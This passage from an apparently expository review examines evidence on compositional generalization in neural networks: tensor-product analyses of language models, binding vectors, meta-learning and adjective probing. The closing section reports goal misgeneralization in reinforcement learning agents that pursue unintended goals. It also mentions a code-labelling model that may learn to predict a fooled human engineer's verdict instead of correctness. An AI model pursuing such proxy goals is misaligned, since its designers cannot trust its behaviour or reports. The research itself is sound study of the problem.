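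where $\circ$ joins two expressions, $\star$ is an operator that learns to predict the state of the whole from the states of the parts, $d$ is the mean squared error, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many phrases. An additive code has zero error with addition as the operator. An and Du allow more complicated operators too, and average the errors of three types. They fit a separate operator for each modifier, such as "twice", and for each connecting word, such as "then".

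The commands combine verbs like "jump" with "twice", "thrice" and "then", and small transformers were trained on them from scratch. In most experiments the training commands had at most two verbs and the test commands had between five and twelve, so the test is more like SCAN's test of longer sequences than its test of new uses of "jump". The error was computed from phrases in the training set, so it could be used to predict generalization, unlike the additivity scores that Uselis and colleagues calculated from all pairings.

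An and Du then inserted up to 15 meaningless words, such as "foo", at random places in the training commands, and tested the networks on commands without them. As the number of inserted words increased, the error for modifiers rose from about 0.002 to 0.012, and accuracy fell from about 47 to 42 per cent. A curve fitted to the average error and accuracy at each noise level accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in average accuracy ($R^2 = 0.73$).

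That is a close relationship, but the noise could have produced it by affecting the two quantities separately. Accuracy fell steadily as noise increased, so the number of meaningless words alone was enough to rank the conditions by accuracy. Accuracy also varied by only five points across the conditions. Comparing networks with the same amount of noise but different random seeds would have been more informative.

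The other experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations. Increasing the depth from one layer to ten hardly changed the error or the accuracy, which fits the theory but leaves little variation to predict. Networks trained only on commands with one verb had higher error and lower accuracy than the rest. But those commands never contained "then", so the networks' failure on five verbs joined by "then" is unsurprising.

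There is a more basic problem with what the error measures. An and Du don't use a state that the network itself computes for the whole phrase. They define the state for "jump twice" as the average of the states at its two words:

$$h_{\text{jump twice}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(h_{\text{jump}} + h_{\text{twice}}).$$

An operator that receives both states can predict this perfectly by averaging them. It would do so for any network, including an untrained one, and any remaining error would come from the operator's failure to learn to average. The version that An and Du use in regularized training does receive both states. Their general definition for modifiers gives the operator only the state for "jump". Half of the target is then still a copy of the input, and the error reduces to

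$$\tfrac{1}{4}\,d\big(h_{\text{twice}},\ \hat h_{\text{twice}}\big),$$

where $\hat h_{\text{twice}}$ is the operator's implied guess at the state for "twice". This does measure something, because a transformer's state at "twice" depends on the words before it. But meaningless words also change that state. If the phrases came from the noisy training commands, as the description suggests, the error could rise just because the surroundings of each phrase had become more varied, even if the network combined "jump" and "twice" as well as before.

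The definition might also explain why noise barely affected the error for "then". An and Du again define the state of the whole as the average of its parts and give the operator both parts, so the error should be small whether or not the network can join commands. They instead take the small effect of noise as a sign that the network could still join commands.

An and Du's experiment with regularized training is better evidence because it changes the network while keeping the data the same. They added the modifier error at two layers to the training loss and compared these networks with ordinary ones that had the same seeds and amounts of noise. The error fell ($p = 1.1 \times 10^{-4}$) and accuracy on the longer commands rose ($p = 0.023$), though they show the size of the improvement only in a plot. The penalty seems to have helped, but the operator can satisfy it by averaging, and a network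 can lower a mean squared error by shrinking all its activations. A penalty on activation size alone might have worked equally well and would be a useful control.

A stricter version of the measurement would use the state at the end of the phrase, fit the operator for "twice" on "walk", "look" and "turn", and test it on "jump". Competing methods include forecasts made from the training data alone. *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy* (2025), for example, bases its forecast on how evenly the training set distributes its parts. *Information Structure in Mappings* (Conklin, 2025) cites earlier work in which no existing internal measure could predict a model's behaviour, so even modest success on the stricter test would be useful.

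### Learning from many small grammars

Researchers more often reason in the opposite direction, inferring what networks can represent from their systematic behaviour. The best-known example is *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, in which Lake and Baroni (2023) write that they have successfully addressed Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. They kept the transformer's basic design and trained it on 100,000 episodes, each with its own randomly generated grammar. In each episode, the network receives some study examples and has to answer new queries. Because the grammar changes, memorizing what a word meant in an earlier episode doesn't help.

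In the test grammar, "dax" means a red circle, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one. "Fep" repeats the preceding colour three times, so "dax fep" is red red red. "Kiki" swaps what comes before and after it, so "dax kiki lug" is blue red. The network had to work out these meanings from 14 examples, with its weights fixed. Twenty-five people did the same task.

| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
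| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct when the answer was longer than any study example's | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Share of errors that translated each word as one colour | 24.4% | 56.3% |

The first two figures are similar partly because Lake and Baroni deliberately trained the network to make two kinds of human mistake about as often as people did. The figures in the table come from sampling the network's answers. When they instead took the network's most probable answer to each query, the best of ten training runs got every query right, which is stronger evidence of systematic behaviour.

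On the older tests, a similar procedure, which kept changing what the words meant, raised a transformer's score on new uses of "jump" from 0.7 per cent with ordinary training to 99.8 per cent. The transformer trained this way made errors in less than 1 per cent of cases on the word tests in COGS, but it got nothing right on SCAN's longer sequences or the new structures in COGS. Lake and Baroni conclude that meta-learning succeeds when a new episode resembles the training episodes, even if its queries differ from its study examples, but that it won't by itself make a standard network generalize to episodes unlike those in training.

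Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, dispute that the network is systematic even within those limits. They agree that a training method that reliably produced compositional abilities would count against Fodor and Pylyshyn, so the disagreement is largely about reliability. They found that 179 of the 200 validation episodes used a grammar with the same combination of functions as a training grammar, differing only in the names of words and colours. The network could have memorized these combinations and learned only to attach new labels to them.

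This objection doesn't apply to the comparison with people, because Lake and Baroni excluded from training any grammar that matched the one in that test, even if its words and colours were renamed. Attaching the right labels after seeing 14 examples is also an achievement, though a narrower one than learning an unfamiliar kind of rule.

The errors that Woydt and colleagues found are harder to dismiss. They ran the trained network ten times on each query in the validation episodes, and in the worst episode only 41 per cent of its answers were correct. In that episode, the network regularly treated the word for "twice" as if it were the word for "thrice". In another, it grouped the words of most queries in an unintended but consistent way, but gave varying answers to a query of almost the same form. A network trained to imitate human mistakes will make some errors when sampled, but confusing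 "twice" with "thrice" doesn't look like either of the mistakes it learned.

How much this matters depends on the standard for systematicity. Woydt and colleagues require a systematic learner to avoid unsystematic errors consistently. In the original experiment, people got about a fifth of the queries wrong. Their errors mostly followed recognizable patterns, but we don't know how they would have done on the network's worst episode. "Human-like" may therefore fairly describe the network's performance on the grammar that people saw, but it is a poor basis for predicting performance on other grammars, since ten queries on one grammar did not reveal the trouble with "twice".

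Like Vegner and colleagues, Woydt and colleagues recommend inspecting a network's representations, though they would also accept much broader testing on unfamiliar cases. In *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025) inspected the representations of a small transformer they had trained on similar episodes. The transformer answered 98 per cent of held-out episodes correctly.

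Suppose the study examples are A = red, B = blue, D = pink and "A S D = pink red", and the query is "B S A". The word S swaps its neighbours, so the answer is "red blue". Tang and colleagues found that the network gets there by matching positions:

1. It marks each colour with its symbol's position in the query. Red gets "third", because A is the third item in "B S A", and blue gets "first".
2. It looks at the example for S. The first colour in the example's answer is pink, which belongs to D, the third item in "A S D". The second is red, which belongs to A, the first item.
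3. It therefore outputs the colour marked "third" and then the colour marked "first", which gives "red blue".

The positions serve as roles and the colours as fillers. The procedure doesn't depend on which symbol has which colour, so it should work for new assignments, as it did in the held-out episodes. Tang and colleagues also swapped the position information for two symbols inside the network. As predicted, the component that selects the output shifted its attention to the other colour. The swap did not fully control the answers, because several components contribute to them.

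Lake and Baroni's network may work differently. But if it also copies patterns from its study examples in this way, we would expect errors in the episode with "twice". The only study example that contained "twice" applied it after "thrice", to produce six circles, so the network had no plain example of "twice" to copy. Researchers could test this explanation by sorting the 200 validation episodes by whether every function has a plain example, and checking whether the errors are concentrated in episodes where a function lacks one.

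## Roles and fillers in large language models

Tang and colleagues found that positions serve as roles inside a small transformer they trained on invented grammars. The strongest evidence that large language models use similar codes after training on ordinary text comes from *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, by R. Thomas McCoy, Paul Soulos, Tal Linzen and Paul Smolensky, who proposed tensor products. They tried to write an equation for the whole activation vector, rather than search for individual units or directions, and then ran the network on the equation's output.

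### Replacing activations with an equation

They call the method DISCOVER. Their simplest example is a recurrent network trained to reverse lists of letters, so that Q M Z becomes Z M Q. One half of the network, the encoder, compresses the list into a single vector $E$, and the other half, the decoder, writes the answer from that vector. The analysis has three steps:

1. Choose the fillers and roles. Here the fillers are the letters, and a role could be a letter's position from the left, its position from the right, or both together.
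2. Fit the equation
$$\hat{E} = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b,$$
adjusting the filler vectors, the role vectors, $W$ and $b$ until $\hat{E}$ is as close as possible to $E$ on many lists. The sum is a tensor product representation, and $W$ and $b$ stretch, rotate and shift it to match the network's own vectors.
3. Give the decoder $\hat{E}$ in place of $E$, and count how often the whole answer is still correct on lists that the fit did not use.

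Such an equation cannot fit just any set of vectors. With roles counted from the left, for instance, it requires that

$$E_{\text{QMZ}} - E_{\text{QS}} + E_{\text{VS}} = E_{\text{VMZ}},$$

which has the same form as the equation for red triangles in an additive code. Roles counted from the left did in fact fit the reversing network badly. Roles that combined both positions fitted almost perfectly, with at least 99.98 per cent of answers correct in each of ten training runs.

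McCoy and colleagues repeated the analysis on four kinds of network and three list tasks, and the combined roles gave at least 97 per cent on average in every case. The number of adjustable parameters doesn't explain this, because a scheme that defined each letter's role by its two neighbours had 729 roles instead of 21 and did worse. A scheme that ignored letter order failed on all three tasks, but it worked reasonably well for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order doesn't matter.

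A good fit shows that the equation contains everything the decoder needs, but the researcher supplies the roles, and they may include information that the network doesn't encode. If a network recorded only positions from the left, for example, an equation with positions from both the left and the right would also fit, with the extra information unused.

### Full stops in seven models

A language model has a vector for every token at every layer, rather than compressing a sentence into one vector. McCoy and colleagues began with the full stop, the first token where a model that processes text from left to right could have information about the whole sentence. They studied seven open models, including GPT-2-XL, Llama-3.1-8b and Gemma-3-27b.

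They first checked that the vector at the full stop encodes the sentence, by training a separate transformer to reconstruct the sentence from that vector alone. The transformer reconstructed sentences like "The spy helped the poet" perfectly. On sentences with more varied grammar, it usually reproduced more than half of them word for word. They then gave it the output of a fitted equation instead of the vector. With subject, verb and object as roles, it still reconstructed every simple sentence correctly.

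For the varied sentences, roles based on word order worked much better than roles based on grammar. Retraining the transformer to write out a grammatical analysis instead of the sentence did not change this. The transformer's representation of the full stop seems closer to a numbered list of words than to a parse tree.

The experiment shows how the information is arranged but not whether the language model uses it, because a new system, trained for the purpose, read the vectors.

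### Six tasks on GPT-OSS

McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and three ways of rewriting English sentences (into the passive, the present tense and a question). The model answered 76 per cent of the syllogisms correctly and at least 94 per cent of the items in each of the other tasks.

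They replaced GPT-OSS's vectors with the equation's output at all 25 layers, for the whole input except the fixed instructions and examples. The model then had to write its answer from these replacements. The best equations assumed that each token's vector describes that token and every earlier one, with roles specific to the task. In "The spy helped the poet", for example, the vector at "poet" would include "spy" in the role "subject noun, as seen from the object noun". With these roles, accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the unmodified model's on every task.

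This is much stronger evidence than a successful probe, because the researchers discarded the original vectors and the model still did the task.

However, the equations don't explain how GPT-OSS identifies which noun is the subject. The researchers wrote a parser for each task to assign the roles, and the equations used the parser's output. If GPT-OSS would have misparsed an unfamiliar sentence, replacing its vectors with ones built from a correct parse could hide the mistake.

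### Moving "clever"

An equation made of separate terms also allows precise edits. Take "The spy helped the clever poet". To make "clever" describe the spy, the researchers subtract one term and add another:

$$x' = x - W(f_{\text{clever}} \otimes r_{\text{object adjective}}) + W(f_{\text{clever}} \otimes r_{\text{subject adjective}}).$$

Here $x$ is the model's own vector, not the approximation. They make the corresponding edit at every layer and every token whose vector should represent "clever". If the edit works, GPT-OSS should respond as if its input had been "The clever spy helped the poet".

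The model gave the intended answer in an average of 90.3 per cent of trials across 31 kinds of edit, with 100 trials of each. The table gives some examples.

| Edit | Intended answer |
|---|---|
| Change one number in an expression, such as the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 | 98% |
| Swap two numbers in an expression | 98% |
| Change which function a program calls | 95% |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 95% |
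| Move an adjective from object to subject | 98% |
| Move a relative clause from object to subject | 96% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from object to subject | 89% |

In GPT-OSS, editing only a word's own vectors usually worked almost as well as a broader edit for replacing the word with another, but not for moving it to a new role. The model seems to store a word's identity mostly at the word itself and to spread its role over the tokens that follow.

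McCoy and colleagues tested whether the edits change a word's grammatical role or only its position, using pairs of sentences such as "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" and "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian". In both, moving "popular" to the librarian takes it from fifth word to eighth, but the grammatical change is different. If only word order mattered, the edit calculated for one sentence would work on the other. With prepositional phrases like these, edits calculated for the other sentence worked at most 7 per cent of the time, while the correct edits worked at least 94 per cent of the time. With relative clauses, edits from the other sentence sometimes worked in more than half of cases, so the roles there are probably a mixture of grammar and position.

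### Pairs withheld from the analysis

An equation can fit well without describing a general way of combining roles and fillers. With enough dimensions, each role and each filler can have its own dimension. The tensor product then has one cell for every pair, as in the grid of sixteen coloured shapes, and $W$ becomes a lookup table with an unrelated vector for each pair.

McCoy and colleagues therefore withheld some pairs from the fit. For example, they could fit the equation on sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, then use the fitted equation to construct the vectors for sentences in which "scientist" was the subject. A lookup table would have an arbitrary entry for "scientist as subject".

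They compared the results with a demanding baseline. Suppose the list is A M C D Q W, and the fit never included A in first place, C in third or D in fourth. An equation with no general way of combining letters and positions might still know which letters are present and put M, Q and W where they belong. That leaves three letters for three gaps, which it could fill in $3! = 6$ ways, only one of them right. With $n$ withheld pairs, the baseline is

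$$\frac{1}{n!},$$

which is 100 per cent for one pair, 50 per cent for two, 17 per cent for three and less than 1 per cent for five. The test therefore tells us nothing with one withheld pair and a great deal with five.

The equations clearly beat the baseline for the full stops in all seven language models, except at the first layer of some. They also clearly beat it for GPT-OSS on every task except arithmetic. During tuning, with two pairs withheld, scores were between 94 and 100 per cent on the non-arithmetic tasks and 43 per cent on arithmetic, below the 50 per cent baseline.

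McCoy and colleagues don't explain the exception. The fit used only ten digits, and each position was missing three of them. It may also matter that GPT-OSS has to multiply. If a later token's vector already contains the product of two numbers, a sum with one term per number won't reproduce that vector in general. The equation could still succeed on familiar pairs if GPT-OSS can recalculate the product from the numbers.

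The results for full stops depended on a penalty that encouraged the equation to use few dimensions. In three models, accuracy with five withheld pairs was between 86 and 90 per cent with the penalty and zero without it. The familiar pairs alone were therefore compatible with both a systematic equation and one that failed on the withheld pairs. This doesn't undermine the finding, because no penalty could have recovered the missing vectors if they followed no pattern.

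The researchers held these pairs out of their own analysis, but not out of the language model's training data. GPT-OSS was presumably trained on many sentences with a scientist as the subject. In the coloured-shapes example, the equivalent is to train a network on all sixteen objects, fit an additive code to fifteen of its vectors, and predict the sixteenth. A correct prediction shows that the network represents red triangles in the same way as other red things and other triangles. It doesn't show what the network would have done if it had never been trained on a red triangle. McCoy and colleagues state that they were testing how regular the code is, and that they withheld nothing when training the networks they analysed.

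### Approximately symbolic

The debate that Fodor and Pylyshyn started has two familiar positions. Eliminativists think the success of neural networks lets us drop symbols from theories of thought. Implementationalists, including Fodor and Pylyshyn, think a network can behave like a symbol system only by implementing one. McCoy and colleagues favour limitivism, which Smolensky proposed in 1988. On this view, networks approach symbol systems in some limit but only approximate them in practice.

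McCoy and colleagues point out that their edits usually worked but failed about a tenth of the time. In the experiment with full stops, the transformer that reconstructed varied sentences had trained only on the model's own vectors. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS, it was nevertheless right more often with the equation's approximations (96 per cent) than with the model's own vectors (71 per cent). They conclude that the model's vectors contain a noisy version of a role and filler code, which the equation cleans up.

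That seems plausible, but neither result is decisive. Some edits may have failed because the researchers chose slightly wrong roles. One might also expect the procedure itself to produce the improvement from 71 to 96 per cent, because the equation receives the exact words and their positions, and fitting it averages away whatever else affects the vectors. What it removes could be noise or information about meaning that GPT-OSS needs but the reconstruction task doesn't. McCoy and colleagues suggest that departures from a strict code may help models handle the less regular parts of language. They also don't specify which limit they mean (more training, larger networks or less noise, for example), which makes limitivism hard to test.

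If a network's code is approximate, we can roughly predict that the network will handle short structures better than long ones. If it recovers each pairing correctly 99 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it will get a structure with twenty pairings entirely right only about 82 per cent of the time.

### The missing "queen"

Networks often fail on new combinations, which is surprising if they have such regular codes. McCoy and colleagues mention the networks in COGS that were trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject and made errors when it was an object. They suggest that a network may develop a compositional code only for the combinations it was trained on.

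Their illustration is word2vec, the lookup table of word vectors. In a well-known result, its vectors approximately satisfied

$$\text{king} - \text{man} + \text{woman} = \text{queen}.$$

Later researchers questioned how well this holds, but McCoy and colleagues accept it for the sake of argument. If the training text had never included "queen", the left side of the equation would still give a point, which might be exactly where "queen" should be. But training would not have placed the word there, so its entry would be arbitrary.

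The example shows that compositional vectors don't guarantee compositional generalization. Whether it explains failures in transformers is less clear, and McCoy and colleagues leave that question to future work. A transformer also starts with a table of word vectors, but it computes the vectors for phrases and sentences. When it first reads "hedgehog" as an object, it applies the same weights that it applies to "cat" as an object. It has no separate entry for "hedgehog as object" that could be left untrained, so regularity across hundreds of other nouns is better evidence about "hedgehog" than it would be in word2vec.

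Still, two versions of the problem could survive in a transformer. The first involves the word's embedding. If "hedgehog" occurs only as a subject, nothing in training pushes its embedding toward the properties that later layers use to identify an object. Something like this seems to have happened to "jump" in Lake and Baroni's recurrent networks, where training on the word by itself left its state unlike those of the other verbs.

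The other concerns the shared weights, which can still treat familiar pairs as special cases. Lippl and Stachenfeld's memorization leak is one example. Another is the decoder that Liang and colleagues trained to draw bumps. It computed its pictures instead of looking them up, but it still failed in the hole.

DISCOVER could help determine whether the encoder or the decoder causes a failure to generalize. A researcher could train a network on sentences in which "hedgehog" is never an object, fit the equation to its encoder, and use it to construct the vector for "hedgehog" as an object. If the decoder answers correctly from the constructed vector but not from the network's own, the decoder can generalize and the encoder caused the failure. If the decoder fails on both, a regular code in the encoder wasn't enough for generalization.

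This experiment is feasible for small networks. For a model like GPT-OSS, few ordinary words will be missing from any grammatical position, so the "queen" problem is more likely to arise with rare combinations that are hard to list.

### Binding vectors

A model can't store some combinations in a lookup table beforehand, because the text it is reading creates them. If a passage puts Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, the model has to track which person goes with which country, and the next passage may pair them differently. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models do this by adding matching labels to the two members of each pair.

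In their account, the vector at a person's name or at a country is a sum of two parts:

$$\text{person: } f(\text{Alice}) + p_1, \qquad \text{country: } g(\text{France}) + c_1,$$

while Bob has $p_2$ and Thailand has $c_2$. Asked about Bob, the model looks for the country whose label matches his. The labels carry no information about Bob or Thailand, so they work for any pair. Wattenberg and Viégas describe this as encoding by reference instead of by value, and warn that someone searching for meaningful features may find nothing to interpret in such a vector.

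To test the account, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference $c_2 - c_1$ by averaging over 500 passages. They added it at the first country and subtracted it at the second, which should make the model link Alice to Thailand. The table shows how often LLaMA-30b still answered according to the original text.

| Labels exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second |
|---|---|---|
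| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries' labels | 0% | 3% |
| People's labels | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Exchanging both sets of labels restores the match, and accuracy recovers as predicted. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

Addition is enough here because each name and each country has its own token. A single vector for the whole passage would need something like a tensor product to preserve which name goes with which country.

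The labels are also fairly general. Feng and Steinhardt removed them from passages with three people and three countries, which reduced accuracy to chance, about a third. Inserting labels estimated from a task about fruit raised accuracy to 80 per cent, and labels from a task about coloured shapes raised it to 71 per cent, compared with 88 per cent for labels from the original task. The edits worked better in larger models. But the labels did not transfer well from a task with longer answers, and on one question-answering task the model used a different mechanism.

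This procedure comes closer to explaining systematic behaviour than most structure researchers have found in language models, because it applies to pairings absent from the model's training data. However, Feng and Steinhardt tested it on only two or three pairs at a time.

### Longer lists

Later studies described the mechanism in terms of order, with the model identifying Bob's pair as the second and then retrieving the country from that pair. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested whether this holds for longer lists in *Mixing Mechanisms*. They ran a model on one text and, just before it retrieved its answer, replaced its activations at the last token with those from another text.

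| Pair | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question about | Tim | Ann |

Without any intervention, the model would answer the question in text A with "tea". Suppose we replace the activations with those from text B while it answers. If the new activations encode the position of the pair, which is second in text B, the model will answer "jam". If they encode the name "Ann", it will answer "ale". If they contain a pointer to the answer itself, it will answer "pie".

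With twenty pairs or groups in the list, position almost completely determined the answer at the beginning and end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20 per cent of answers, and many of the rest came from neighbouring groups. There, the model relied more on the name and the pointer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found this pattern in nine models from three families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

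The earlier account was therefore correct for the short lists on which researchers had established it, but it described longer lists poorly, even though only the number of pairs had changed. A role like "eleventh" seems less distinct from its neighbours than "first" is, and Smolensky's analysis of tensor products shows how similar role vectors can cause one filler to intrude on another.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also used their account to predict the model's answers. For Gemma-2-2b, they varied the position, the name and the pointer independently over twenty places, giving 8,000 combinations. They fitted a formula that adds the three influences to 70 per cent of these combinations and kept the rest for choosing settings and testing. On a scale where 1 means identical probabilities, the formula's agreement with the model was 0.95. A formula using position alone scored 0.44, worse than treating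 every answer as equally likely (0.50). This is one of the clearer cases in which an account of a model's internals predicts its behaviour on combinations that the researchers did not use to build the account. However, the predictions concern edited activations in lists of a fixed length. As the researchers inserted more irrelevant text between the groups, the influence of the name weakened and the position became less precise.

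### What a search for units would find

If language models do combine roles and fillers in a general way, a search for individual features could easily miss it. In the DISCOVER equation, once we fix a role, the contribution of a filler is a linear function of the filler's vector. Each role therefore acts as a matrix, and "cats chase dogs" becomes

$$x = A_{\text{subject}}\, f_{\text{cats}} + A_{\text{verb}}\, f_{\text{chase}} + A_{\text{object}}\, f_{\text{dogs}} + b.$$

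Wattenberg and Viégas considered an idealized case in which a sparse autoencoder is trained on such vectors. If $A_{\text{subject}}$ and $A_{\text{object}}$ are sufficiently different, the vectors for "cats" in the two roles point in nearly unrelated directions, and the autoencoder will probably learn a separate unit for each. They call these duplicates echo features. Echo features could also explain why the best direction for predicting a model's behaviour is sometimes not the best one for changing it, since a probe may pick up one echo while the output depends more on another.

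The network that produced units such as "cats as subject" and "cats as object" has a general operation for turning any noun into a subject, even though a list of those units looks just like the features that Fodor and Pylyshyn dismissed. One could check for such an operation by using some nouns to estimate the matrix that maps subject units to object units, then testing the matrix on other nouns.

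Researchers have found shared structure of this kind in a model that plays the board game Othello. Earlier work had shown that linear probes can read the state of the board from the model's activations. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) factored these probes into one vector per square, one vector per colour, and a matrix that binds them, and recovered the original probes from these factors. The seemingly separate directions for each combination of square and colour were largely products of a few shared parts. These parts are easy to guess from the rules of Othello, whereas the units in a language model are seldom easy to guess.

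### Adjectives and nouns

Most of this evidence comes from tasks that the models do well. *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) compared internal structure with performance on tasks where the models are less reliable. It tested twelve models, with a base model, a version trained to follow instructions and a larger version from each of four families.

One of their tests is to decide whether an adjective carries over from a specific noun to a more general one. A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal. Another is to decide whether a sentence stays true when an adjective is added. If a runner set a new record, then the runner set a record, but if police arrested an alleged thief, they may not have arrested a thief. The third, which has only 45 items, is to decide, for example, whether a trenchcoat or a turncoat is closer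 in meaning to a coat.

Linear probes and similarity measurements detected these distinctions better than chance in all the models, regardless of size or training. But the models' answers varied widely. On the test with added adjectives, Llama-2-7B scored 78 out of 100, while its instruction-trained version scored 18. Dhar and colleagues conclude that models reliably encode compositional information but don't consistently use it, and they acknowledge that they have not shown a causal connection between the two.

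A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that some models may give the same answer to every question. The scores are F1 scores averaged over the two possible answers, weighted by how common each answer is. On the test with cars and elephants, five of the twelve models scored exactly 33.33. A model that always gives the same answer gets this score if that answer is right for half the questions, because its F1 is 2/3 for that answer and 0 for the other. On the test with added adjectives, three models scored exactly 78.49, which a model would get by always giving an answer that is right about 85 per cent of the time. If it always gave the rarer answer instead, its score would be very low. Much of the variation may therefore reflect which answer a model gives by default more than how it combines adjectives with nouns.

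The probes' success is also weak evidence of composition. Each probe trained on thousands of labelled examples, while the models had only a prompt. If the same adjectives occur in the probe's training and test sets, it could do fairly well without using the noun, by learning that "small" and similar words usually don't carry over. Withholding some adjective-noun pairs from the probe's training set, as McCoy and colleagues did with roles and fillers, would show whether it had learned more than that.

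## Combined goals in reinforcement learning agents

Dealing with a combination can mean judging whether an adjective applies to a noun, or pursuing an object because it has two properties. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts by trial and error, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a numerical reward. If the reward always comes from a yellow line, researchers can later see whether the agent chooses a yellow object that isn't a line or a line that isn't yellow.

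### The yellow line

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in randomly generated mazes. They then tested it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, not counting mazes where the red line blocked the way.

In goal misgeneralization, an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend. Choosing the yellow gem counts as an example only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines. The platform game CoinRun provides a clearer case. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

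In CoinRun, the network's value estimates poorly predicted what the agent would do. The network has a critic, which estimates how much reward to expect, and an actor, which chooses the moves. The critic's estimates were highest near the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. From these estimates, one would expect the agent to stop at the wall. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there.

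### Four goals that fit the same training data

The yellow-line agent could have learned any of at least four goals:

| Object | "Yellow" | "Line" | "Yellow and line" | "Yellow or line" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (in training) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Yellow gem | yes | no | no | yes |
| Red line | no | yes | no | yes |

All four earn the same reward in training, so the reward can't favour one over another. What the agent learns depends on the network's design and on chance. The same problem arises outside mazes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of a model trained on accurate labels for computer code. It may learn to predict either whether code is correct or what a human engineer would say, and these predictions differ only on code that fools the engineer.

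The choice between the gem and the red line therefore has no correct answer and is not a test of systematic generalization in the usual sense. In the grids of coloured shapes, each colour usually appeared with at least two shapes, which gave a network some chance to learn colour and shape separately. Here yellow appeared only on lines, and neither red things nor gems appeared as goals.

A unit that fires whenever a yellow line is in view fits all four columns. To find out which column applies, a researcher would have to record the unit's response to yellow gems and to red lines, then activate it artificially to check that the agent heads for whatever the unit responds to. A true "yellow and line" unit would not fire for either test object, so its activity could not be used to predict which one the agent would choose. Since the agent reliably went to the gem, something other than a conjunction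 unit presumably guided it.

### What the agents saw

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* that the original comparison between colour and shape wasn't quite fair, because shrinking the images for the agent made the lines invisible about half the time but the gems only about a fifth of the time. They built a simpler maze without this flaw and trained more than 1,000 agents in it.

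In the first experiment, 100 agents differed only in their random seed, which determined their initial weights and training mazes. Most still preferred the yellow gem to the red line, although several had no preference. But many chose the line when it was green.

The agents receive each image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue light. Yellow is bright in both the red and green grids, so an agent can find a yellow line by using either. Against a black background, an agent that relies on the green grid can detect a yellow gem but not a red line. It will go to the gem and seem to favour colour over shape. If the line is green, the agent can detect both objects and may choose by shape.

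With black backgrounds, the agents split roughly evenly between preferring red lines and preferring green lines. This preference accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to the red line, which supports the explanation but leaves the rest of the variation unexplained. One agent preferred green lines to red lines, and red lines to yellow gems. This evidence comes from the agents' choices, and examining how each network uses the three grids would be more direct.

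If the explanation is right, the best label for a goal unit in some of these agents is "bright in the green grid". A search through formulas built from "yellow" and "line" would not find that label, much as Mu and Andreas's search had no label for vertical rails.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to reach a white line. Only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. All 512 were trained with the same procedure, so nobody could have identified that agent from a description of the training. Internal measurements would be especially useful for finding such agents before they act, but the study included none.

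### Adding up colour and shape

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well agents' choices between objects can be described by adding a value for each object's colour to a value for its shape. They trained 298 agents in mazes to reach objects such as a red cross or a blue ring. Some agents had one goal, and others had two in succession. They then had each agent choose between two objects, using 276 pairs and 100 mazes per pair.

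The agents' preferences were fairly coherent, though nothing in training had required them to be. The researchers used three-quarters of the pairs to give every object a score for each agent, similar to a chess rating. The scores predicted which object the agent preferred in the remaining pairs about 90 per cent of the time.

In their model of these preferences, the value of an object is

$$V = v_{\text{colour}} + v_{\text{shape}},$$

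and if the agent reaches one of the objects, the probability that it is A and not B is $1/(1 + e^{V_B - V_A})$. The model calculates the values from the agent's training history. In a simplified version, training raises the goal's total value to a fixed level, and its colour and shape share the increase in proportion to how salient each is to the network. The estimated saliences include 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamonds. After training on a red cross, "cross" should therefore have about two-thirds of the value. After training on a red diamond, "red" should have slightly more than half.

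The real agents fit the model, but they illustrate it more than they test it, because they also helped determine the saliences. The agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while the one trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Overall, shape mattered more than colour, the reverse of the result with the yellow gem, so it seems unwise to expect either to matter more in general.

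The model identified the preferred object in 88 per cent of pairs where the agent had a clear preference, or 79 per cent when Brown and Young excluded episodes in which the agent reached neither object. The model's error was almost as low on training histories they had not used to fit it. Values from the first goal often persisted after training on the second, so a version of the model that ignored the first goal was right in 77 per cent of pairs rather than 88.

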